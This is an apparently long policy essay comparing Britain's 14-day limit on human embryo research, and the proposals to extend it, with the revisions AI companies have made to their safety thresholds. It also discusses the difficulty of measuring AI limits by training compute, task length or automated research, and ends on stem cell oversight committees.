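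The limit stayed in place while British law became more permissive in other ways. In 2001 Parliament added research into serious disease to the purposes for which scientists could use embryos. The HFEA later approved the creation of cloned embryos for research. It also approved a treatment that combines the nucleus of one woman's egg with another woman's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The law also came to cover embryos that mix human and animal material, with the same limit of 14 days or the appearance of the streak, whichever comes first.

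### How the limit spread

Chan found that almost every country that specifically permits embryo research has some version of the 14-day rule, though some of these countries' rules have little in common beyond the number. Matthews and colleagues list Canada, South Korea and Sweden among those that put the limit into law. National laws differ on whether the limit is day 14, the appearance of the primitive streak, or a combination of the two. Israel regulates embryo research but sets no specific time limit, while Austria, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey ban it. China and India restrict it to the first 14 days, but neither has a national authority that oversees it.

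The United States, where the 14-day limit was first proposed, never made it a general law. The expert panel that opposed human-animal chimeras in 1994 endorsed the limit, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* records. Researchers cannot use federal money for work on human embryos, but a privately funded laboratory may legally grow one for more than 14 days. Scientists there follow the limit as a professional norm.

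### The first real test, in 2016

For 25 years after the British limit came into force in 1991, nobody could reach it. Accounts differ on how close scientists came. Matthews and colleagues say that when the limit was set, scientists could keep embryos alive for five or six days. Cavaliere puts the maximum before 2016 at about seven days, and Warnock says that nobody had passed nine days.

Until 2016, cultured embryos had generally failed at around the stage when they would implant in the womb. That year, a team at the University of Cambridge and another at Rockefeller University in New York used new culture methods to get embryos through that stage in a dish, where they continued to organise themselves without any tissue from a mother. Cavaliere reports that the embryos lived for 12 to 13 days. Both teams then ended their experiments and cited the 14-day rule as the reason.

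The Cambridge scientists could have gone to prison if they had continued past 14 days. The New York team faced no such law, so its decision to stop is better evidence that the rule could restrain scientists by itself. But it is only one decision, and nobody knows how much the team gave up by stopping. Chan thought that scientists could probably grow an embryo past 14 days by then, but that the embryo would most likely fail soon afterwards.

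### Did the rule restrain anyone?

The 2016 experiments also strengthened an old complaint about the rule. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, repeated it in December 2026, when an ethics body proposed a 30-day limit. She said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that when Britain adopted the rule, scientists could keep embryos alive for only a few days, so the ban hardly restricted them. Once they seemed able to keep embryos alive past the limit, she said, they began asking for a longer one. She wondered whether the rule had ever been a moral constraint, or only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

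People often describe the rule as a compromise, but Matthews and colleagues argue that the concessions were unequal. Opponents of embryo research gave up the complete ban they wanted, while scientists gave up only experiments they could not yet do. On their account, the rule became a real compromise only when technology made those experiments possible. A Progress Educational Trust article, *should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, likewise describes the question as "distinctly theoretical" until the 2016 experiments.

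Smajdor is right that the rule did not hold scientists back before 2016, but it also had to make embryo research politically possible. In 1983 the committee had received a few hundred hostile letters and could not assume that Parliament would allow any research at all. Warnock recalls that when the 1990 Act came before Parliament, opponents predicted that any limit would soon be ignored, as they believed had happened with limits on late abortion. She thought that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could answer this slippery slope argument. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* likewise attributes the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it fostered. In an article that Cook quotes in *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, even the bioethicist Sophia McCully, who wants a 28-day limit, says that the rule "both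 governed and enabled" the research.

It is hard to say how much of that trust came from the 14-day limit. Franklin cites a comparative study which found that none of the HFEA's controversial approvals caused the kind of uproar or deadlock seen in Germany and the United States. This fits the defence of the rule, but Britain also had a national regulator, criminal penalties and long public consultations, and no one can separate their effects from those of the limit itself.

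The American case suggests that the choice of 14 days does not by itself explain the British success. HEW's board proposed the same limit five years before Warnock did, after hearings across the country, and American scientists still cannot use federal funds for embryo research. Chan argues, more convincingly, that the exact day mattered less than having a limit that people considered legitimate, a way to enforce it, and serious penalties for breaking it.

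The years of perfect compliance before 2016 are no evidence of whether scientists would have obeyed a limit they could break. Warnock wrote that critics could now argue, "though of course not prove", that the rule had survived only because no researcher had the technique to break it. Scientists had persuaded her that they would learn a surprising amount from two or three more days, but she wanted to keep the limit for the time being, partly to avoid proving the critics right.

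Since 2016, obeying the limit has meant giving up possible research, which makes compliance better evidence that the rule restrains scientists. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thought it likely in 2025 that scientists had been able to exceed the limit for almost ten years. Matthews and colleagues wrote in 2021 that scientists still appeared to respect it, whatever its legal status in their country. But how much outsiders know about compliance depends heavily on where the laboratory is. In Britain, an HFEA inspector can ask for the dates showing how long an embryo was kept. No federal inspector does the same in a private American laboratory, and a team there that kept an embryo to day 16 would not have to tell anyone.

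## What happened when scientists could pass day 14?

Since scientists became able to grow embryos almost to the 14-day limit, four organisations have called for relaxing it: an international scientific society in 2021, an adviser to the Dutch government in 2023, the HFEA in 2024 and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics on 8 December 2026. None of them can change the law, and no country appears to have lengthened its limit in response. Researchers have also learned to grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, and the legal definition of an embryo may not cover these structures.

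### From 14 days to 28, then 30

The Nuffield Council held a workshop on the question soon after the 2016 experiments and did not propose a change. Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* quotes the Council's former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, as writing that the workshop found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from growing embryos for longer. He thought Parliament would want a much clearer scientific case.

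The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose voluntary guidelines are the main international standard, acted first. Its 2016 guidelines prohibited growing a human embryo past 14 days, and in May 2021 it took that experiment off the prohibited list. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) describes how a working group of eleven scientists and ethicists debated for 14 months. Most of them favoured a longer limit and some dissented, but all eventually agreed to drop the prohibition.

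Supporters of a longer limit pointed to the third and fourth weeks, when many pregnancies fail and the heart and nervous system begin to form. They argued that researchers would need embryos of about 26 to 30 days to learn how defects in these organs arise. Other teams had already kept monkey embryos alive for up to 21 days, so the work looked feasible. Those who favored waiting argued that the second week had only just become accessible, and that scientists should first show the public what they had learned from the original compromise.

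The ISSCR dropped the prohibition but set conditions for research past day 14. According to BioNews, published by the charity Progress Educational Trust, the work would need broad public support in the country concerned, its law would have to allow it, and a specialised committee would have to find the extra time justified. In The Hastings Center's *Human Embryo Research Beyond 14 Days* (2021), Sheetal Soni and Françoise Baylis point out that the ISSCR urged others to consult the public but had dropped the rule without doing so itself. Some of the scientists behind the 2016 experiments also helped to write the new guidelines, including Ali Brivanlou of Rockefeller University, a member of the working group. Soni and Baylis quote the embryologist Daniel Brison's warning that without clear public backing, "we risk being accused of changing the rules out of expediency".

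In autumn 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands proposed a 28-day limit. According to BioNews, its committee found it difficult to identify any moment when growing an embryo for research stops being acceptable, so it based the limit on what scientists could learn rather than on a new equivalent of the primitive streak. Organs begin to form between days 14 and 28, and the committee thought neither animals nor cultured human cells could adequately show how.

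That reasoning explains why research should continue past day 14 better than why it should stop at day 28, since day 29 would be informative too. In 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* had offered a reason to stop. It proposed a limit of four or five weeks because researchers find it very hard to obtain miscarried or aborted embryos from that period. They can get tissue from later stages in other ways, so they have less need to grow embryos in a dish beyond that limit.

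In November 2024, the HFEA proposed the same maximum as the Dutch committee, 28 days. Scientists would have to apply case by case to go past day 14, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The HFEA cited evidence that the public would support this if regulation were robust. The Progress Educational Trust (PET), which favours the change, lists that evidence: a YouGov poll in 2017, an Ipsos survey in 2022 and a public dialogue in 2023. PET also argues that the present limit discourages even projects that would end before day 14, because projects that come close to the limit struggle to get permission and funding.

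Right To Life UK, a campaign group, says that the HFEA ignored overwhelming opposition in its consultation on changing the law. Both sides may be describing their evidence accurately. Anyone can answer a consultation, so the replies show how strongly the most committed people feel, while a poll is meant to measure what everyone thinks. The Warnock committee faced a similar problem when it counted its letters in 1983.

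### The Nuffield proposal

The Nuffield Council began its full review in 2025 and said as late as June 2026 that it did not aim to argue for a particular outcome. In December it did recommend one. The announcement from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) proposes a system with two limits:

1. Parliament would set a ceiling of 30 days in law.
2. A team that wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific time limit for its own project. The HFEA would make that limit a condition of the licence, monitor it and enforce it.

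Suppose a team wants to watch the primitive streak develop and persuades the HFEA that this requires 18 days. If the team kept an embryo until day 20, it would break its licence, even though the law allowed other projects to reach day 30. An inspector could still check compliance by counting days, as Warnock wanted, but would have to look up each project's limit.

The council says 30 days would give scientists more scope to study the closure of the neural tube and the beginnings of organs. It expects the knowledge to improve IVF, prevent some miscarriages and explain some developmental conditions. The HFEA's proposed limit of 28 days would cut the ISSCR working group's window of 26 to 30 days in half, so the two extra days matter if the working group was right.

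Before deciding, the council commissioned a public dialogue with Sciencewise, a programme that funds public discussion of science policy. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes two stages. In the first, community organisations helped to run conversations with 129 people from 21 groups, including people with relevant personal experience and people whom research often overlooks. The second was a citizens' summit whose participants broadly reflected the UK population. They met six times in February and March 2026 and heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith. Norah Fogarty of King's College London, quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the number of summit participants as 110, while Sciencewise says "around 100".

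Participants at the summit considered keeping the rule, setting a new fixed limit, or deciding case by case without one. Most wanted a fixed limit in law but disagreed about where to put it. They also said that research must never continue once an embryo could feel pain or have any experience. Nuffield's two-part design follows these views fairly closely. The dialogue shows support for a firm limit and strong oversight, but it gives little evidence about whether the public accepts 30 days in particular, because the organisers did not ask anyone to vote on the options.

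Britain's legal limit is still 14 days, and only an act of Parliament can change it. *British Scientists Want to Create More Human-Animal Embryos for Experimentation* (2026), an article on the anti-abortion news site LifeNews, objects that a proposed extension would also cover embryos that mix human and animal material.

### Embryo models

A longer limit would not settle what to do about embryo models, which researchers grow from stem cells, without fertilisation, to imitate part or all of an early embryo. Researchers can make them in large numbers and alter them more easily than real embryos. Models have no fertilisation date from which to count 14 days, and BioNews reported in 2023 that Britain had so far treated them as legally distinct from embryos. The Dutch committee wanted its country to treat the most complete models as "non-conventional embryos" with a 28-day limit, because nobody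 could rule out their developing into a person.

Embryo models advanced quickly. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel published *Complete human day 14 post-implantation embryo models from naive ES cells*, which described models made from stem cells alone. The team said that none corresponded to a stage later than day 14. Another group kept some blastoids, which are models of the blastocyst, in culture for up to 21 days after making them, and these seemed to keep developing in an organised, embryo-like way.

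When the ISSCR wrote its 2021 guidelines, scientists had published only a few such models, mostly using mouse cells. The working group decided not to apply the 14-day rule to models and classified them by the tissues they contained. An "integrated" model contained the cells that form the body and the supporting tissues around it, such as those that help form the placenta. It needed full review by a specialised committee. A "non-integrated" model lacked some or all of the supporting tissues, and researchers normally only had to report it. The group assumed that a model without these tissues could not develop very far.

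That assumption failed within four years. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers learned to skip the blastocyst stage and build models of later stages. Mouse embryo models developed the beginnings of a nervous system and a heart, and some models organised themselves without placenta-forming cells. Even gastruloids, which the 2021 guidelines classed as non-integrated, could form complex structures when researchers supplied the chemical signals that the missing tissues normally send. Under the 2021 guidelines, a model could therefore become more like an embryo and still escape review because it lacked one type of cell.

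A second ISSCR working group re-examined the rules and recommended dropping the distinction and reviewing every organised, three-dimensional human model that contains derivatives of pluripotent stem cells. The table compares how the two sets of rules treat some of the main types of model.

| Type of model | What it imitates | 2021 guidelines | 2025 recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, patterned colonies | The arrangement of cells after implantation, in two dimensions | Report only | Exempt |
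| Gastruloids | Parts of the embryo after implantation, without the main supporting tissues | Report only | Full review |
| Peri-gastruloids | A similar stage, with one of the two main supporting tissues | Report only | Full review |
| Blastoids | The blastocyst, with both supporting tissues | Full review | Full review |

The change loosened the rules for flat colonies and tightened them for most other models. Researchers must now explain why a simpler model would not work and propose a time limit tied to the stage of development they want to study. They must report to the committee as the work proceeds and ask again if they need more time. Clark and colleagues say an open-ended limit is "never appropriate". Their approach resembles the Nuffield Council's project limits, except that it sets no maximum.

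The 2025 update also extended an existing prohibition. The ISSCR had already forbidden transferring a human embryo model into a womb, and a new recommendation forbids growing one to the point where it might survive outside the body, a process called ectogenesis (ISSCR, 2025). Clark and colleagues wanted the ban to cover every purpose, including commercial ones, because companies and others had raised the possibility of bringing a laboratory-grown embryo to viability. No laboratory is close to doing this, so the new ban, like the 14-day rule when it was introduced, does not yet prevent any work that scientists are able to do.

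In *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, Lewis and Holm (2026) welcome the update but find gaps in it. Committees usually review one protocol at a time. A laboratory could develop placental tissue under one protocol, a model of the womb lining under another and a partial embryo model under a third, and might face full review only when it combined them. Lewis and Holm propose that researchers consult the committee as soon as they plan a step that would make a later model more complete. They also say the guidelines need clearer criteria for partial models that form some features of a whole embryo.

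The ISSCR has no legal power to enforce any of this. Britain has its own voluntary code for embryo models. When the update came out, BioNews reported that the code's supporters were still seeking money for the committee and public register it called for.

### Do limits move when they start to matter?

The order of events supports Anna Smajdor's charge that scientists asked for a longer limit once the old one began to restrict them. She adds that the case for 30 days relies on benefits promised by scientists, who stand to gain most directly from the change. Michael Robinson of the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, quoted by LifeNews, asks why 36 years of research have not produced the "miracle cures" that supporters once promised. Embryo research has helped make IVF more successful, as Clark and colleagues note, but that is a more modest achievement than curing genetic disease.

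Thompson gives the regulator's reply to the charge in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*. He says that scientific possibility is not a sufficient reason to change the law, but that it does require people to ask whether the law should change. This seems right, because nobody can say what is lost by obeying a limit until someone can reach it. People who reconsider the limit honestly will therefore begin at about the same time as people who merely find it inconvenient.

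The way Britain has handled the proposed revision is better evidence. Scientists who want more time cannot extend the limit themselves. The HFEA can recommend a change but cannot make one, and the Nuffield Council spent well over a year gathering evidence and public views before it took a position. Ten years after the first embryos came close to day 14, the limit still applies and the debate continues. This is roughly how a democracy should change a rule that many people regard as a moral boundary.

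The ISSCR's 2021 decision looks worse by the same standard, because it came before the public discussion and involved scientists whose work had reached the 14-day limit. The decision had little practical effect in Britain, where the law still applied, but potentially more in the United States, where a privately funded laboratory had only professional guidelines to follow.

Revising the limit slowly and with public consent also does not guarantee that the new limit will hold. If Parliament accepts 30 days because of what scientists could learn by then, scientists can make the same argument for 40. The summit insisted that research stop before an embryo can feel pain, which would eventually rule out further extensions, but probably not the next one.

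### How AI companies changed their thresholds

AI companies have revised their limits much more often, each on its own authority. Anthropic published its first thresholds in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. None has held anything like the citizens' summit before a revision.

OpenAI's largest revision of its framework took effect on 15 April 2025 and loosened it in two ways. The revision stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe. The original framework had barred the release of any model that still rated High for persuasion after safeguards, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI had rated its o1 model Medium, one level below that. OpenAI said it would manage the danger in other ways, such as rules for how its models behave and restrictions on using them for political campaigns. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its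 requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly.

Google DeepMind added its threshold for harmful manipulation five months after another leading company removed its limit on much the same danger. It said the revision drew on its work with experts in industry, universities and government. The two companies made opposite decisions, whereas embryo researchers in different countries have mostly kept to the same 14-day limit for decades.

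Anthropic made a smaller change, relaxing a security requirement days before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the list of attackers against whom it had to secure a model at its third safety level, excluding sophisticated insiders such as employees with access to the systems that handle the model's parameters. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level of protection. It did so as a precaution, before it was sure that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections. Anthropic recorded the change to the list in the policy's public change log, and its rules required the board to approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

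In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic made a much bigger change, replacing its original promise to pause whenever safeguards were not ready with the two narrow promises to delay that remain today. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would favour careless competitors. It also said that it often could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it could not meet the strictest security standards without help from governments and the rest of the industry.

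The same revision raised the threshold for automated research. The October 2024 threshold applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The current one requires that a model replace the whole research staff or that the pace of progress double. Anthropic tightened other parts of the policy by adding regular Risk Reports and outside reviewers, and its separate threshold for sabotage covers some of the dangers that the old research threshold addressed. But Anthropic weakened its promise to stop as models came closer to the abilities that would have triggered it.

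The criticism that people change limits once those limits start to restrict their work is therefore stronger against AI companies than against embryo researchers. When the ISSCR dropped its prohibition, a scientist in Cambridge still had to stop at day 14 because Parliament had not changed the law. At an AI company, the people who would lose out because of a limit can rewrite it, and the new version can take effect at once. California's law requires the company to explain the change publicly, but does not require anyone outside the company to agree to it.

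A company could fairly answer that it cannot wait ten years to correct a threshold. The ISSCR's rules for embryo models also went out of date in four years, and the society fixed them with a quick, targeted update instead of waiting for its next full revision. But that update mostly added oversight, and if a quick change makes a rule too strict, researchers lose some time and the society can relax it later. A company that quickly loosens an AI threshold too far may release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

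A company can also keep its old rule in force while it writes a new one, as OpenAI did when it assessed Astra. But nothing outside OpenAI prevented it from changing the threshold before the assessment.

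## Could an AI limit be as clear as 14 days?

An inspector can enforce the 14-day rule with a calendar and a laboratory's records. Nobody has found an AI limit that is as easy to apply. A cap on training compute comes closest, but it restricts capabilities less as developers learn to train more capable models with the same compute. Limits on what a model can do address the danger more directly but are much harder to check.

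Day 14 is easy to apply for four reasons:

1. The count has a known start. A laboratory mixes the egg and sperm on a particular day and writes the date down.
2. The limit matches a visible event, because the primitive streak appears at about the same time.
3. Every embryo that keeps developing goes through the stages in the same order. If researchers stop before the streak, the embryo has no nerve cells either, and nobody needs to test for them.
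4. The count cannot drift. Better culture methods keep embryos alive for longer, but day 14 is the same stage of development now as it was in 1984.

Embryo models do not meet these conditions. They have no fertilisation date and researchers can skip stages, which makes a limit hard to apply. A comparison of three possible limits shows that AI models have more in common with embryo models than with embryos.

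| Condition | Training compute | Length of task a model can complete | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known start | Yes | No, testers estimate it | Only a baseline that someone has to choose |
| Visible event | No | No | No |
| Same order for every model | No | No | No |
| No drift | The unit is fixed, but it buys more ability each year | Testers must replace the tasks as models improve | Companies can redefine it |

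### Training compute

A training run starts from zero operations. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but value it because regulators can measure and forecast it early. A law would have to specify what happens when a developer resumes training an old model, just as the 1990 Act had to specify how to count the days of a frozen embryo, but drafters can solve that problem.

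However, the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are round numbers, and no known ability appears in models at either.

Models also do not acquire abilities in a fixed order. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. They then looked for scores that the scale predicted badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Two models with the same overall score can therefore differ in the ability a regulator cares about.

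Drift is the most serious problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, collects estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls. They range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year.

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer needs 10^26 FLOP to give a model some dangerous ability, and that a law forbids training runs of that size. Two years later, the developer would need:

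- at the slow rate, 10^26 ÷ (3 × 3), or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP
- at the fast rate, 10^26 ÷ (60 × 60), or about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The developer could then legally build the model that the law was meant to prevent, using 11 per cent of the forbidden amount at the slow rate or 0.03 per cent at the fast one. If the original run took 10,000 chips, a run of the same length on the same type of chip would take about 1,100 at the slow rate or three at the fast one.

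The rate of efficiency gains may depend on the size of a developer's training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers adopted the transformer design, and they later found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. A developer who stayed below a compute limit might therefore gain less than the headline rates suggest, and the limit would last longer. But this evidence is partly extrapolation and stops in 2023.

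Training compute also doesn't include the computation a model uses after training, and developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer on each problem. The 14-day limit never required restrictions on other embryology research, but Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict some AI research, including work on more efficient training, to keep a compute limit useful for more than a few months.

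### The length of task a model can complete

METR measures the ability of AI models in human time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If a law set a limit of 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, models would reach it after log₂(160 ÷ 27), or about 2.6, doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would take a little over nine months, until late August 2027. In embryo research, 37 years passed between the American proposal of 1979 and the 2016 experiments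 that first came close to day 14.

Setting a higher limit does not help much. To stay ahead of this trend for five years, the limit would have to be about 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 years of one person's full-time work, and METR could not time anyone on a task that long.

The measurements are also imprecise. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The interval was this wide because METR had few very long tasks, and models could already do most of them. With the same proportional error, an embryo dated at 14 days could be anywhere from 6 to 77 days old. METR has since introduced harder tasks, but a regulator that relied on such tests would have to keep replacing them as models improved.

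The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But the time horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were all wrong by about as much as people differ from one another. That would move the date when models reach 160 hours by more than four months either way.

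The same increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

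A law would also have to specify whose tasks count. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert scores from a different index. Even so, a limit of "160 hours" that did not specify the tasks would give developers much room to argue.

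### A named ability

A limit could instead apply to the ability people fear, such as automating AI research. This would address the danger directly, but someone would still have to decide when a model has that ability.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. This definition explains the idea clearly, but a company never actually faces that choice, so an inspector could not observe when its preference changed.

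If a laboratory keeps an embryo for too long, its records show the day on which it broke the law. It can be harder to tell when an AI company has crossed a threshold, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which a doubling of the pace of AI progress can meet. In the first week of November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had.

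Cotra relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusually deep access to the company's internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as about twice the earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, so the central estimate is approximately at the threshold, and the range includes values well below and well above it.

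Small differences in a threshold's wording would change whether it has been met. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, which does not require automation to explain the whole increase, but it would not meet a rule that required AI alone to double the pace.

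A rule about how much AI speeds up individual researchers would probably have taken effect much earlier. In Cotra's simple model, overall progress depends on better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so this faster improvement requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that the present figure is about ten times, because good ideas become harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. A law against AI that "doubles the speed of AI research" could refer to any of these quantities.

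The parts of a named ability may also arrive at different times. Based on observations from September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. Yet by October, Anthropic's overall pace had roughly doubled. In separate tests on real work at the research group Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

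Outsiders can check little of the evidence about Anthropic. The company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything would not have settled the matter.

Controlled experiments could make some of these judgments firmer. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to use one of two AI models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. A regulator could repeat an experiment like this. But the pilot covered one task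 and compared the two models only with each other, so it does not show how much either speeds up research relative to working without AI.

### Agreement and danger

Even a perfectly measurable AI limit would be harder to set than the 14-day rule, because setting it in the wrong place could endanger people. The Warnock committee needed a limit that people could accept despite disagreeing about what they owe an embryo. It could have chosen day 13 or day 15 without endangering anyone, so a partly arbitrary number was good enough.

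A limit meant to prevent harm is more like the weight limit on a bridge. A 20-tonne limit is dangerous if the bridge collapses under 15, even if everyone agreed on the number. If the bridge can safely carry 60, heavier lorries take a long detour needlessly. An AI limit can likewise be set too late to prevent the harm, or so early that people lose useful medicines, software and research.

A fixed limit on compute can be too strict at first and too lax later. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP today and a government forbids runs above 10^26. The limit is then ten times lower than it needs to be. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the ability will take only 10^26 FLOP after about two years and one month, and from then on the limit will be too lax. If efficiency improves sixtyfold each year, that will happen in less than seven months.

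Some industries have limits closely tied to danger. Koessler and colleagues note that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft maker can estimate that probability from the failure rates of parts and systems, but AI developers have no comparable record to work from.

Limits on AI and on embryo research are partly alike. Choosing one in a billion as the acceptable risk is partly a moral decision, and AI needs the same kind of decision. A public inquiry like Warnock's could help to make it. Experts would then have to work out which abilities push the risk above that level, and public agreement can't make their calculation correct. Embryo research also has one limit of the bridge kind. The participants in Britain's citizens' summit insisted that research stop before an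 embryo could feel pain. If they were wrong about when that happens, the embryo would suffer regardless of what they had agreed.

### The case for a crude limit

A rough limit that inspectors can check may still prevent more harm than an accurate one they cannot. A developer can dispute for months whether its model "dramatically accelerates" research while it continues training. The number of operations in a training run is much harder to dispute if inspectors can see the records.

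Koessler and colleagues rank estimates of risk as the best basis for a limit in theory, followed by capability and then compute. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a limit based on them gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination, and capability as the main trigger for safeguards.

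*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes a similar trade-off in regulation generally. Specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. For frontier AI, the chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding more rules as knowledge improves. This advice assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The argument for a crude rule is stronger where regulators cannot see those practices well enough to judge them.

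The case for a limit that outsiders can verify is strongest between rival countries. China has little reason to trust an American company's judgment that its model falls just short of automating research, and the United States has little reason to trust a Chinese company's. Chips are easier to verify than these judgments. Barnett points out that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one may take only a few, so inspectors are much more likely to catch a forbidden training run than to find every copy of a model afterwards.

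These arguments justify a crude limit only if it starts well below the expected danger and someone outside the companies can lower it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise lawmakers to plan from the start for changing the numbers, and for replacing the measure itself if it stops working.

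The law could set the reductions in advance. A limit of 10^26 FLOP in 2027 could fall to a third of its value each year, to 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029. Anyone could look up the limit for a given year, so the rule would keep much of the simplicity of the 14-day limit. The schedule would keep up with efficiency gains at the slow end of Barnett's range but would soon fall far behind at the fast end, so a regulator would also need the power to lower the limit ahead of schedule.

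A falling limit would also cover more developers each year, including many whose models are harmless. The law could exempt narrow models in safe fields, as Barnett suggests, but inspectors would then have to check what each model was for as well as how much compute it used. The limit could eventually fall to the amount of compute that ordinary businesses and households own. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

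## What did stem cell oversight committees do, and could AI have them?

Regulators can write a limit carefully, but someone still has to judge whether particular work should go ahead. In American stem cell research, local committees have made many of these judgments since 2005. They review proposals before the work starts, and they can demand changes or refuse permission. Several people who know the committees well think they have been useful, but hardly anyone has measured what they do. AI could have similar committees if companies gave outsiders access to their plans and the power to reject them, but so far companies have agreed to much less.

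### Why the National Academies proposed them

In 2005 American universities already had two kinds of review board. An institutional review board (IRB) protects people who take part in research, and an animal care and use committee protects laboratory animals. Stem cell work often raised questions that neither board covered. The National Academies' *Oversight and Governance*, a chapter of a 2021 report, explains that the federal rules on human subjects do not apply to existing cells if researchers can no longer readily identify the donor. Under these rules, a biologist who used an existing anonymous cell line was not doing research on a human subject.

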